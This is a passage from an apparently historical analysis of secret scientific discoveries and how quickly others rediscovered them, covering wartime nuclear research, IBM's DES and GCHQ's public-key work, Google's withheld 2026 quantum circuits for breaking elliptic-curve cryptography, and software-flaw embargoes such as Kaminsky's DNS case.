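The Americans had better raw material. Manufacturers make graphite from coke, and the purest coke comes from petroleum. Speer Carbon had found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and in May 1942 a test with its graphite brought Fermi very close to a chain reaction. The government then gave graphite the highest priority in war production and took over National Carbon's capacity. Fermi's reactor in Chicago started working on 2 December. Siemens had used American petroleum coke too, but the imports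 stopped in January 1940, before Fermi had measured carbon. The company then relied increasingly on coke from coal, which the German steel industry also needed badly.

Historians such as Mark Walker likewise put more weight on cost and the Army's decisions than on Bothe's number. After the German defeat near Moscow in December 1941, Army Ordnance said it could justify the uranium work only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. It then handed the project to a civilian ministry. The scientists' own modest requests also limited the project's ambition. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he needed, Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer thought the scientists were not serious.

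Some evidence points the other way. In 1947 a former Siemens factory director told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied purer graphite for scientific purposes at any time, but nobody had asked. Heisenberg replied that this was probably right. Park and colleagues suspect the director was thinking of hotter furnaces, which drive off many impurities but leave the boron. Removing boron took a chlorine process invented only in 1947. Still, a published American figure would have given the Germans a reason to ask in 1940, when they had more time and their Army was still interested.

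Publishing the figure might therefore have led Germany to a larger effort on graphite, and perhaps to a working reactor. It is much less likely that Germany would have built a bomb before the end of the war. The United States had the carbon figure from the spring of 1940, with better graphite and far more money than Germany, and it tested its first bomb only in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Secrecy also kept the figure from Britain, an ally. French scientists who escaped there in 1940 preferred heavy water, and the British followed their lead and thought carbon an unlikely choice.

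### Who else thought of plutonium

The idea in Turner's paper was easier to rediscover than the carbon figure because it required no new experiment. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg's in Berlin, reported to the Army in July 1940 that a reactor could turn uranium-238 into a new element suitable for an explosive. He expected the element to be neptunium, but a recent letter by McMillan and Abelson had reported that neptunium decays within days, so he had probably reached the idea without their letter. Fritz Houtermans, who worked in a private laboratory in Berlin, described the route to an explosive through plutonium in August 1941.

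In Britain, Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather at Cambridge also concluded in 1940 that plutonium should undergo fission. They could have read the Berkeley letter, so their work is weaker evidence that the idea would have emerged without publication. On 28 December 1940 John Cockcroft recommended investigating plutonium in a letter to the British scientific liaison officer in Washington, who passed it to Lawrence. The British did not pursue plutonium themselves because they wanted to concentrate their few scientists on uranium-235.

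### Flerov and the missing papers

Soviet physicists benefited from their foreign colleagues' publications. The historian David Holloway gives an example in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). In 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, who studied chain reactions, calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of explosive material. They relied on the critical-mass paper that Peierls had hesitated to publish in 1939, which he and Otto Frisch had used in 1940 to reach a similar conclusion in Britain. The German invasion of June 1941 stopped most Soviet work on fission.

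Georgii Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, wanted to restart Soviet nuclear research. He had failed to convince his colleagues or government officials when he noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. This account comes from a 1995 review of Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in the New York Review of Books.

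Breit's committee protected the contents of the withheld papers but did little to hide that they were missing. The gap in the journals hinted that secret research existed, much as an announcement without details would have. TIME magazine reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had publicly announced voluntary censorship of American scientific journals. It added that so little new research was free of secrecy that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice.

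Flerov's letter probably had less effect than popular accounts suggest. Stalin did not order a research project until 28 September 1942, five months after the letter, although Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says he promptly set up a bomb programme in response. By then he also had other information. In October 1941 a spy in London had sent Moscow the British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap and nothing came of it at first, but further intelligence about German work followed. The reviewer of Holloway's book doubts that the letter alone would have made a difference. The project stayed small until after Hiroshima.

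### What each delay was worth

Withholding Szilard's reactor paper caused little or no delay in Germany. Weart lists French, German and Soviet researchers who, like Szilard, concluded between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would work if someone found a suitable moderator. Heisenberg completed the second part of his report on 29 February 1940, the same month Szilard finished his paper. If the paper had been published, its detailed calculations might still have helped other groups, and its appearance in a leading journal might have convinced governments that had ignored their own physicists.

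Withholding Anderson's thesis probably delayed German access to such data by some months. Before the graphite experiment of January 1941, Bothe and Arnold Flammersfeld had mixed about four tons of uranium oxide with water to measure an important part of the absorption that Anderson had studied. The Germans had their own data less than nine months after he withdrew the thesis. The data suggested to them that a reactor with heavy water was possible in theory. Earlier access might have encouraged them, but there is no evidence that the lack of it held them up.

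The carbon measurement stayed secret for much longer. The German Army still had no accurate figure in February 1942, when it rejected graphite 22 months after Fermi and Anderson's experiment. Of the four papers, this is the only one whose absence could plausibly have affected a major German decision. But the Army's reasoning suggests that a better figure would probably not have changed the decision without better graphite.

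Turner's idea stayed secret from Germany for about two months at most, since he sent his paper to Szilard in late May and Weizsäcker wrote his report in July. The delay had almost no military value, because nobody can produce plutonium in quantity without a working reactor, and Germany never built one. If secrecy did keep the Germans from plutonium, the withheld carbon figure was more likely the reason than Turner's withheld paper.

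## Secret discoveries in cryptography, 1970 to 1994

In the early 1970s, two groups made important discoveries in cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, and kept them secret until outsiders had made the same discoveries. By 1974, IBM's engineers had a powerful method of breaking ciphers, and mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ had worked out public-key encryption. Both were cases of state secrecy. GCHQ's mathematicians worked for the government, and IBM kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and protects American ones. The dates are unusually clear in both cases.

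### IBM's cipher and the attack it resisted

IBM began developing a cipher because a bank wanted to protect the messages between its cash machines and its computer. Without that protection, a thief who found the message that authorises a payment could send copies of it and empty the machine. The National Bureau of Standards adopted the cipher in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for sensitive but unclassified government data. Banks came to use it for electronic transfers.

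DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key and 16 rounds of the same operation. In each round, it combines half of the block with part of the key by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. It then looks up the result, six bits at a time, in eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which returns four bits. Without the S-boxes, the cipher would be linear, and an attacker could solve it with simple algebra.

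The attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, compares how the cipher scrambles two related messages. The attacker chooses messages a and b that differ in a known way, and gets the target machine to encrypt both. The machine combines both with the same key bits k, so the key cancels out of the difference between them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. The output difference is uncertain, but some values are more likely than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example from the first S-box. When the inputs differ by 110100, the outputs differ by 0010 in eight of the 32 possible pairs. That is a quarter of the time, compared with a sixteenth if all 16 output differences were equally likely. An attacker can combine likely differences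 across the rounds to predict a final difference, and a pair of messages that produces it reveals information about the key.

Don Coppersmith helped design the S-boxes, and his team defended the cipher by making every such chain of differences improbable. Under one rule, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each S-box a chain passes through cuts its probability to a quarter or less. Other rules forced most chains through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes a round. Over 16 rounds, such a chain passes through at least about 26 S-boxes, so its probability is at most 1 in 2.6 quadrillion if the steps are independent.

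One kind of chain avoided this limit by passing through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in between. The designers arranged the S-boxes to make this chain as unlikely as they could, and reduced its probability to about 1 in 234 for every two rounds. The best attack has to follow the chain for twelve rounds, which succeeds about once in 234⁶, or 160 trillion, attempts. The target machine would have to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes of text chosen by the attacker, which would take nearly 40 years at a million bytes a second.

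### The NSA's part

IBM published the entire cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith explains that publishing the reasons would have revealed the attack, which works against many ciphers, and weakened the American lead in cryptography. He writes that after discussions with the NSA "it was decided" to say nothing, but he doesn't specify who decided. But according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), IBM told a workshop in September 1977 that the NSA's tests of the cipher had turned up sensitive information, and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly.

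The NSA had its own reasons for wanting cryptography research kept secret. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists several of the government's worries about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, or notice that their existing ones were weak. American codes also stayed in service for decades, so a new method of attack could endanger equipment that was expensive to replace.

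Accounts differ on how much the NSA contributed to the design of DES. Coppersmith credits IBM's team with the S-boxes, and the Senate committee found that the NSA had only "indirectly assisted" with them. But Dickie George, an NSA official who had helped evaluate DES in the 1970s, told a conference in 2011 that "we had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough, according to the trade publication GCN (2011). George had spent a year reviewing the agency's old notes and found inconsistencies among them. Coppersmith, the committee and George all deny that the NSA planted a hidden weakness. Coppersmith and George had an interest in the answer, and the committee relied on people who did, but the academics who later rediscovered the attack supplied independent evidence that the S-boxes were unusually strong.

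### Rediscovery

Bert den Boer came close to the method in 1988. He broke FEAL-4, a four-round cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, by studying the difference between the encryptions of two related messages. His attack needed 100 to 10,000 chosen messages, and one that Sean Murphy published in 1990 needed 20, according to Matsui's (2018) history of attacks on FEAL.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli computer scientists, had been working on the general method since 1988, and FEAL had prompted their first version of it. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on DES cut down to eight rounds but did not explain how it worked. They presented the method at the Crypto '90 conference in Santa Barbara in August 1990.

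Some people in the audience could tell at once that IBM had discovered the attack first. In a post written that week, *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, Gilmore (1990) pointed out that the attack was faster than trying every key if DES had 15 rounds, but slower if it had 16, the number IBM had chosen. Almost any change to the cipher also made it weaker, even reordering its eight S-boxes. Biham and Shamir later improved the attack until it was faster than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys even for the full 16 rounds, using 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, in a report that Biham's list of publications dates to December 1991.

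According to a note in Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Coppersmith told them shortly before the book went to the publisher that his team had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept it secret for 18 years. He would not tell them whether it was the strongest attack the team knew. He published the design rules in May 1994.

If IBM had explained its design when the government proposed the standard in 1975, the method would have become public about 15 years earlier than it did, and 13 years before den Boer's partial version. The delay was so long largely because almost nobody outside the intelligence agencies was looking. Even in 1982, by Wallerstein's count, the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. In the constant-rate model of rediscovery, the number of other groups was close to zero in 1974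 and rose later. DES helped raise that number by giving academics a serious cipher to study. George said that the NSA lost its monopoly on cryptography as a result.

In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of IBM's design rules from the published S-box tables alone, but they did not discover the attack that the rules were meant to stop.

### Who gained from the silence

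The S-boxes, not the secrecy, kept DES users safe from differential cryptanalysis for as long as they used it. The attack remained impractical even after Biham and Shamir had published every detail. Landau (2000) writes in *Standing the Test of Time* that faster and cheaper chips broke DES. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for $250,000 that decrypted a DES message in 56 hours by trying keys. The short key that made this possible had never been secret. Hellman and Whitfield Diffie had warned about it soon after DES was selected, and estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day.

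If IBM had published the attack in 1975, users of DES would have lost very little. The NSA would have lost more, assuming it used the method against foreign ciphers. How much intelligence it gained this way is not public, so outsiders can't judge how valuable the delay was.

The secrecy harmed users of other ciphers. FEAL's designers described their cipher as better than DES in several respects. After den Boer broke the four-round version, they doubled the number of rounds, but an attack that drew partly on Biham and Shamir's work broke the new version using about 10,000 chosen messages. Ralph Merkle, one of the best cryptographers outside government, designed Snefru, a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short value. In March 1990 a $1,000 reward was on offer for breaking its two-pass version, and differential cryptanalysis broke it. Another designer had proposed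 a faster variant of DES, wrongly believing it was just as secure. Anyone who had replaced DES's S-boxes for fear of a trap would probably have made the cipher weaker.

These designers could have defended their ciphers if they had known about the attack. After it became public, the finalists' designers in the competition to replace DES, which began in the late 1990s, often chose their operations and number of rounds to resist it. Keeping the attack secret also helped lead to its rediscovery, since FEAL was weak because its designers did not know of the attack, and FEAL led Biham and Shamir to find it.

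IBM's team may have missed a weakness in DES by working alone. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needs 2⁴³ messages but does not require the attacker to choose them. Coppersmith recalled that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have made DES more resistant, but the team had not used it. Outside reviewers might have noticed this if they had seen the rules in 1977, though there were so few of them at the time that they might easily have missed it too.

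The silence also made people distrust a sound cipher. Many critics took IBM's refusal to explain the S-boxes as a sign of a "trap door" that would let the NSA read messages at will. The Senate committee investigated and found no tampering, but it could not publish the one fact that would have explained the refusal. George was still answering the accusation in 2011. The critics were wrong about the trap door, but their inference was reasonable, because outsiders could not tell whether IBM was hiding a strength or a weakness. They were right to suspect the agency's influence on the key length, the part of the design that eventually failed. The committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough.

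### Public-key encryption, discovered twice

Two people who want to exchange messages encrypted with DES must first agree on a secret key, which is awkward if they have never met. Public-key encryption removes this problem. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to decrypt it.

The best-known system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the number 3. To send the message 4, anyone can calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33, and send the remainder, 31. The recipient can use the two primes to work out that 7 reverses this, since 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper would have to factor 33 to find the 7. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody in the 1970s knew a practical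 way to factor the product of two 50-digit primes.

In January 1970, James Ellis at GCHQ showed that what he called non-secret encryption was possible in principle, although his scheme was impractical. Clifford Cocks described a version of RSA in an internal paper in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another method in 1974, but GCHQ published none of the three results.

Diffie and Hellman reached the idea on their own and published it in November 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's for agreeing on a key over an open line. Merkle had worked on the same problem independently, and soon developed another system with Hellman. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invented RSA, named after their initials.

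| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Interval | Secrecy ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | den Boer, in part, 1988; Murphy, Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 14 to 16 years | about 1992 |
| Idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | over 6 years | 1997 |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | under 4 years | 1997 |
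| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years | 1997 |

GCHQ waited until December 1997, more than 20 years after the idea of public-key cryptography became public, to release the first of six papers documenting its work. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel. Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts believe GCHQ's claims.

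The British gained little from their lead. In December 1977, a year after Diffie and Hellman's paper, Ellis wrote that people were only now considering possible uses for non-secret encryption. Academics also moved faster once the idea was in print. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's practical system, while the MIT group had RSA within about a year of Diffie and Hellman's paper. This is a single comparison, and Diffie and Hellman had given outsiders more to build on than Ellis's first scheme would have. Still, it suggests how much publishing an idea can speed up the search for a practical method, even when no such method is published with it.

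### Asking researchers to submit their papers

By 1977 the NSA could no longer count on being alone in cryptography research, and its relations with academics began badly. In July an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, giving only his home address, to warn that papers planned for a symposium might break the law on arms exports. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would support the speakers in any court case. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June after protests.

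The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion, while warning that he might ask for a new law if it failed. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of nine, mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, to find a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had been unable to judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary. Instead, they proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay. An author who objected could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could ignore the result.

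Hellman had been one of the NSA's sharpest critics over DES, but he voted for the plan because he had come to accept that the agency had a legitimate concern. Davida alone voted against it. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. He also thought companies' exposure to electronic spying was a greater danger to the country than open research. The history of FEAL and Snefru supports him on this last point, because their designers needed the kind of knowledge the NSA most wanted to contain.

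In practice the NSA held back very little. By 1982 it had reviewed about 46 papers, by Wallerstein's count, and found problems with two, which it settled with the authors. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives 35 papers for the same period, also with two requests for changes. By 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. The NSA would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had withheld a result at its request. Some computer scientists still found that the practice had a chilling effect. These figures cannot measure that effect because they leave out work that people never started.

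The scheme was easy to accept because it required so little. In 1940, Breit's committee could stop a paper before publication, but the NSA received papers at the same time as the journals. MIT sent its cryptography papers to the agency the same day it sent them to other experts for comment. A result might therefore spread before the NSA had formed an opinion, and the agency worried that this would happen with a "blockbuster" paper.

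Foreign research was harder still to control. In January 1987 the US Army had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a method by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues for proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on it in three parts of the world. American computer scientists telephoned the NSA, which apparently intervened, and the order was lifted within two days, officially because the inventors were not American. Three years later Shamir returned to Santa Barbara with Biham to present differential cryptanalysis.

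## The quantum attack circuits Google withheld in 2026

The identification method that the US Army tried to make secret in 1987 was an early use of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. In March 2026, researchers at Google used a modern version to prove that they had found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods needed. They published the resources required but withheld the method. Two months later, a French researcher published a method that needs similar resources.

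### What the circuits would break

To spend bitcoins, the owner signs a transaction with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The private key is a secret 256-bit number, k. The public key is a point on an elliptic curve, Q = kP, which is the sum of k copies of a fixed point P. Software can calculate Q from k quickly, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could work back from Q to k in a practical time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer do it.

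No existing quantum computer is large and reliable enough to run Shor's algorithm on a real key. The size needed depends on the circuit, the sequence of basic operations that carries out the algorithm. Researchers measure a circuit's requirements by counting its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made of hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are the slow operations that take up most of the running time.

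*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported two quantum circuits for attacking the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The fastest earlier circuit needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits. Another earlier circuit needed only 1,100 qubits, but more than 100 billion gates. The Google team estimated that its circuits could run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate.

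Running 70 million gates at about 15 microseconds each takes 18 minutes. An attacker could do half of the calculation in advance, because that half doesn't depend on the victim's public key, and finish 9 minutes after seeing the key. The Bitcoin network records a new block of transactions at random intervals that average 10 minutes, so 9 minutes pass without a new block about 41% of the time (e^−0.9). In those cases the attacker could forge a competing transaction before the network recorded the real one. Slower quantum computers could still attack coins whose public keys have been visible for years, including about 1.7 million bitcoins in an early type of address. Victims would usually be unable to reverse the theft.

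### Publishing a proof instead of the circuits

The same team had published the full details of its improved circuits for attacking RSA. This time, it thought hostile groups had become more likely to use such details. But it still wanted to publish an estimate of the resources the attack would need, because people who overestimate the difficulty may wait too long to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. An unsupported estimate could also do harm, since a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. The team compared its decision to an embargo on disclosing a software flaw, which typically lasts a few months but can last longer if the flaw is hard to fix.

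Google also consulted the US government. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, mention this in one sentence and urge other research teams to follow Google's example. They do not say what officials asked for, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the decision was the researchers' own.

*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, an April 2026 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains such proofs with a simple example. Someone runs a public program that adds two private numbers and prints 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the private input was the circuit. The program tested it on 9,024 random cases of the attack's most computationally demanding step, adding two points on the curve, and checked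 how many qubits and gates the circuit used.

The program generated the test cases from the circuit itself, so the researchers could not simply choose easy ones. A circuit that failed on one case in a thousand would pass all 9,024 tests only about once in 8,000 attempts (0.999^9,024). Someone could make trivial changes to such a circuit until the program generated tests that it passed, but a circuit that failed so rarely would still be good enough for Shor's algorithm.

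The proof was reliable only if the program was correct, and Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found bugs in the program. He forged a proof for a circuit that supposedly used fewer qubits than either of Google's and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original verification software accepted it. Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version on 15 April, about two weeks after the first. The bugs did not affect the team's scientific claims, but until the correction, a reader who relied on the proof alone could not have told a real discovery from a forgery.

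### Ten months of silence and two months of publicity

Craig Gidney explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how the team came to use a proof. He found the improvement around June 2025 and wanted to publish it, as he had with similar ones, but this time he met objections. The concern was that if powerful quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their vulnerable systems in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders. Gidney thought quantum computers were unlikely to arrive that soon, but put the chance above 10%. He accepted the proof as a compromise, partly because he had always wanted to publish one.

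Gidney and his colleagues did not expect the secret to last the year. They had already explained a technique used in the withheld circuits in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. The security consultant Marin Ivezic dates that paper to October 2025 in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). Quantum circuits share many basic parts, so researchers may have to withhold other improvements to keep one secret.

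On 1 June, 63 days after Google's paper, André Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher, who works at the French research institute Inria, took the main idea from an earlier paper by the Google team and credited it. The team's own publications had therefore revealed part of what it withheld, and he rediscovered the rest independently. He also released his code, following the field's usual practice of making results fully reproducible.

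The secret lasted about ten months before the announcement and two months after it. This suggests that the announcement sped up rediscovery, but the timing alone is weak evidence. Outsiders lacked the key technique until October 2025, and if rediscovery had been equally likely at any point between then and June, there would still have been about a one in four chance of it happening in the two months after the announcement.

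Schrottenloher's paper is better evidence, because he presents it as a response to Google's and uses Google's figures as his target. But he might have found the circuits anyway, since he was already working on the same problem and had helped write the paper with the 1,100-qubit circuit. Within days of Google's announcement, a group in China also posted work on reducing the number of qubits, probably too soon for it to be a response.

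Before the announcement, rivals had little reason to suspect that anyone was withholding a result. In December 2025 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, predicted in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of the resources needed to break real cryptosystems. He added that "for all we know, that point may have been passed already". By then Gidney had had his result for about six months. Georgii Flerov had inferred a secret American project from missing physics papers in 1942, but one team's silence is much harder to notice than a whole field's, especially when researchers in that field often take months to write up their work.

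The announcement also drew new people to the problem. Gidney wrote that it had directly prompted a public contest to design better circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved one another's entries. Justin Drake, one of the organisers, also co-wrote the Google paper. By 26 July, less than four months after the announcement, the best entry's score (qubits multiplied by gates) was half that of Google's circuit. The contest set a slightly easier task than a real attack requires, but a version adapted to the harder task also used fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits.

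| Circuit for adding two points | Published in 2026 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | cost only, March | 1,175 | 2.7 |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | cost only, March | 1,425 | 2.1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 |
| Long and colleagues, contest task | July | 1,151 | 1.3 |
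| Long and colleagues, harder task | September | 1,162 | 1.7 |

Long and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because the teams count computing resources differently. They also cannot say how much of the progress was due to AI, because nobody ran the contest without it. Still, the agents did much of the laborious testing and refining, and occasionally helped develop more fundamental changes. If such help becomes common, more groups will be able to look for a result once they know it exists.

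### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher on the day the preprint appeared and concluded, "We should just publish openly." He gave three objections to announcing a result with a zero-knowledge proof. One was that refusing to share a solution attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought wide publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. In the constant-rate model of rediscovery, a hundredfold increase would cut a secret's average life from ten years to about five weeks.

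Gidney also thinks that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He cites George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A commenter on Aaronson's blog post *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* wrote that in 2017 someone announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system without giving the details, and someone else worked it out within a week.

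His last objection is that criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. This is not yet a serious danger, because nobody has a machine that could run the circuits. But if such machines existed, he writes, it would be "idiotic" to announce that you alone knew a much more efficient attack.

All three problems come from announcing a secret, so a team that said nothing would avoid them. But defenders would then keep planning with outdated estimates, as they did during the ten months before March 2026. Gidney's case for openness therefore also depends on his view that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require. Google's proof gave them that estimate, but Ivezic argues that publishing the circuits serves them better because security teams can check the numbers themselves.

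### The case for withholding

Aaronson gives arguments on both sides in his posts. In December 2025 he compared the situation to that of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent the result to the British government instead of a journal. Babbush and colleagues say he advocated total non-disclosure at that point, but his post was more a prediction and a warning to adopt new cryptography quickly.

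A reader of the April post objected to the comparison with Frisch and Peierls, who were hiding that a bomb was feasible, whereas experts already know that quantum computers could break this cryptography. A better comparison is the number of neutrons released by fission, which made a known danger look practical in 1939. Google published the equivalent figure to prompt defenders to act, and withheld only the method.

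Aaronson moved towards open publication early in 2026. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, he writes that the cryptographer Nadia Heninger told him her field had debated the question for decades and decided in favour of publishing, often after a 90-day wait. He still saw a danger in publishing, because companies will gradually offer more powerful quantum computers over the internet and hackers could run a published circuit on one of them. This is probably the best argument for withholding, since it concerns people who could use a circuit but not design one. The argument is weaker for a government that can build its own quantum computer, because such a government could probably design the circuit too.

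By April, Aaronson doubted that the proof would help much, because other groups might soon find the smaller circuit once they knew it existed. Security experts he respected again told him that publishing was right. They said that if publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, that might be what was needed.

How much delay Google gained depends on when Gidney would otherwise have published. If he would have published in March 2026, the delay was two months. If he would have published as soon as he found the improvement, it was about a year, though he says writing up a result often takes him months.

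Even a year is short compared with the time needed to replace the vulnerable cryptography. Babbush and Neven give 2029 as Google's target for the change, and Long and colleagues cite draft US guidance that would disallow the old methods only after 2035. In late April, Aaronson's *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* reported that experts he trusted thought a code-breaking quantum computer should be possible by around 2029, and that the companies racing to build one had no plans to slow down. The circuits would have had to stay secret for at least three more years to protect users who had not switched by then.

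## Software flaws kept secret until they are fixed

Google's researchers compared their withheld circuits to a software flaw under embargo, an agreed period of silence in which others can prepare defences. Researchers report thousands of software flaws a year, enough to measure how often two people find the same one.

### The bet behind an embargo

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers first and the public once a fix is out. Most researchers set a deadline, because maintainers who face no publicity may not fix the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised a 90-day limit.

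Publishing a flaw at once would warn every user, but it would also tell every attacker before a fix existed. Waiting is safer as long as no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime. If one does, the victims have no warning, and some might have switched off the vulnerable feature if they had known. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand says the 90-day wait assumes that the finder is probably alone and that anyone else who finds the flaw will be slow to use it. He says it also assumes that the maintainers have a comfortable head start and that attackers need days or weeks to work out an attack from the fix.

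An embargo is harder to keep when several companies share the flawed code. They have to release their fixes together, because attackers can use the first fix to learn what to look for in the other companies' products. The security blogger Jericho, in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, thinks an embargo between two companies is much more likely to hold than one between twenty. If each company had a 2% chance of breaking the embargo, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 4% with two companies and 33% with twenty. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies published an advisory on a flaw called LogoFAIL eight days before the agreed date.

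### Kaminsky's request for silence

In early 2008 the American researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System, which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers computers use to reach one another. The flaw let an attacker send people who had typed the right address to an impostor's site. It was in the system's design, so it affected software from many companies. Kaminsky told a small group of experts, who met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March, and the companies released their fixes together on 8 July.

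Kaminsky withheld the details until a conference talk on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then, to give network operators about a month to install the fixes. The companies had helped keep the flaw secret by choosing a general defence that did not make it obvious.

On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a German researcher better known as Halvar Flake, published an essentially correct guess about the flaw. He doubted that the silence was giving anyone extra time, because an attacker could reason the same way in private. Matasano, a security firm that had learned the details from Kaminsky in confidence, then mistakenly posted an explanation it had prepared in advance. It soon took the post down, but readers had already copied it. Within days other researchers released working attack code.

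Kaminsky's secret held for 14 weeks after the March meeting, but for only 13 more days once the public knew it existed. Google's circuits followed the same pattern in 2026. Kaminsky's 13 days were still useful because the fix was already available, and every operator who installed it before 21 July was protected when the details came out.

### How often others find the same flaw

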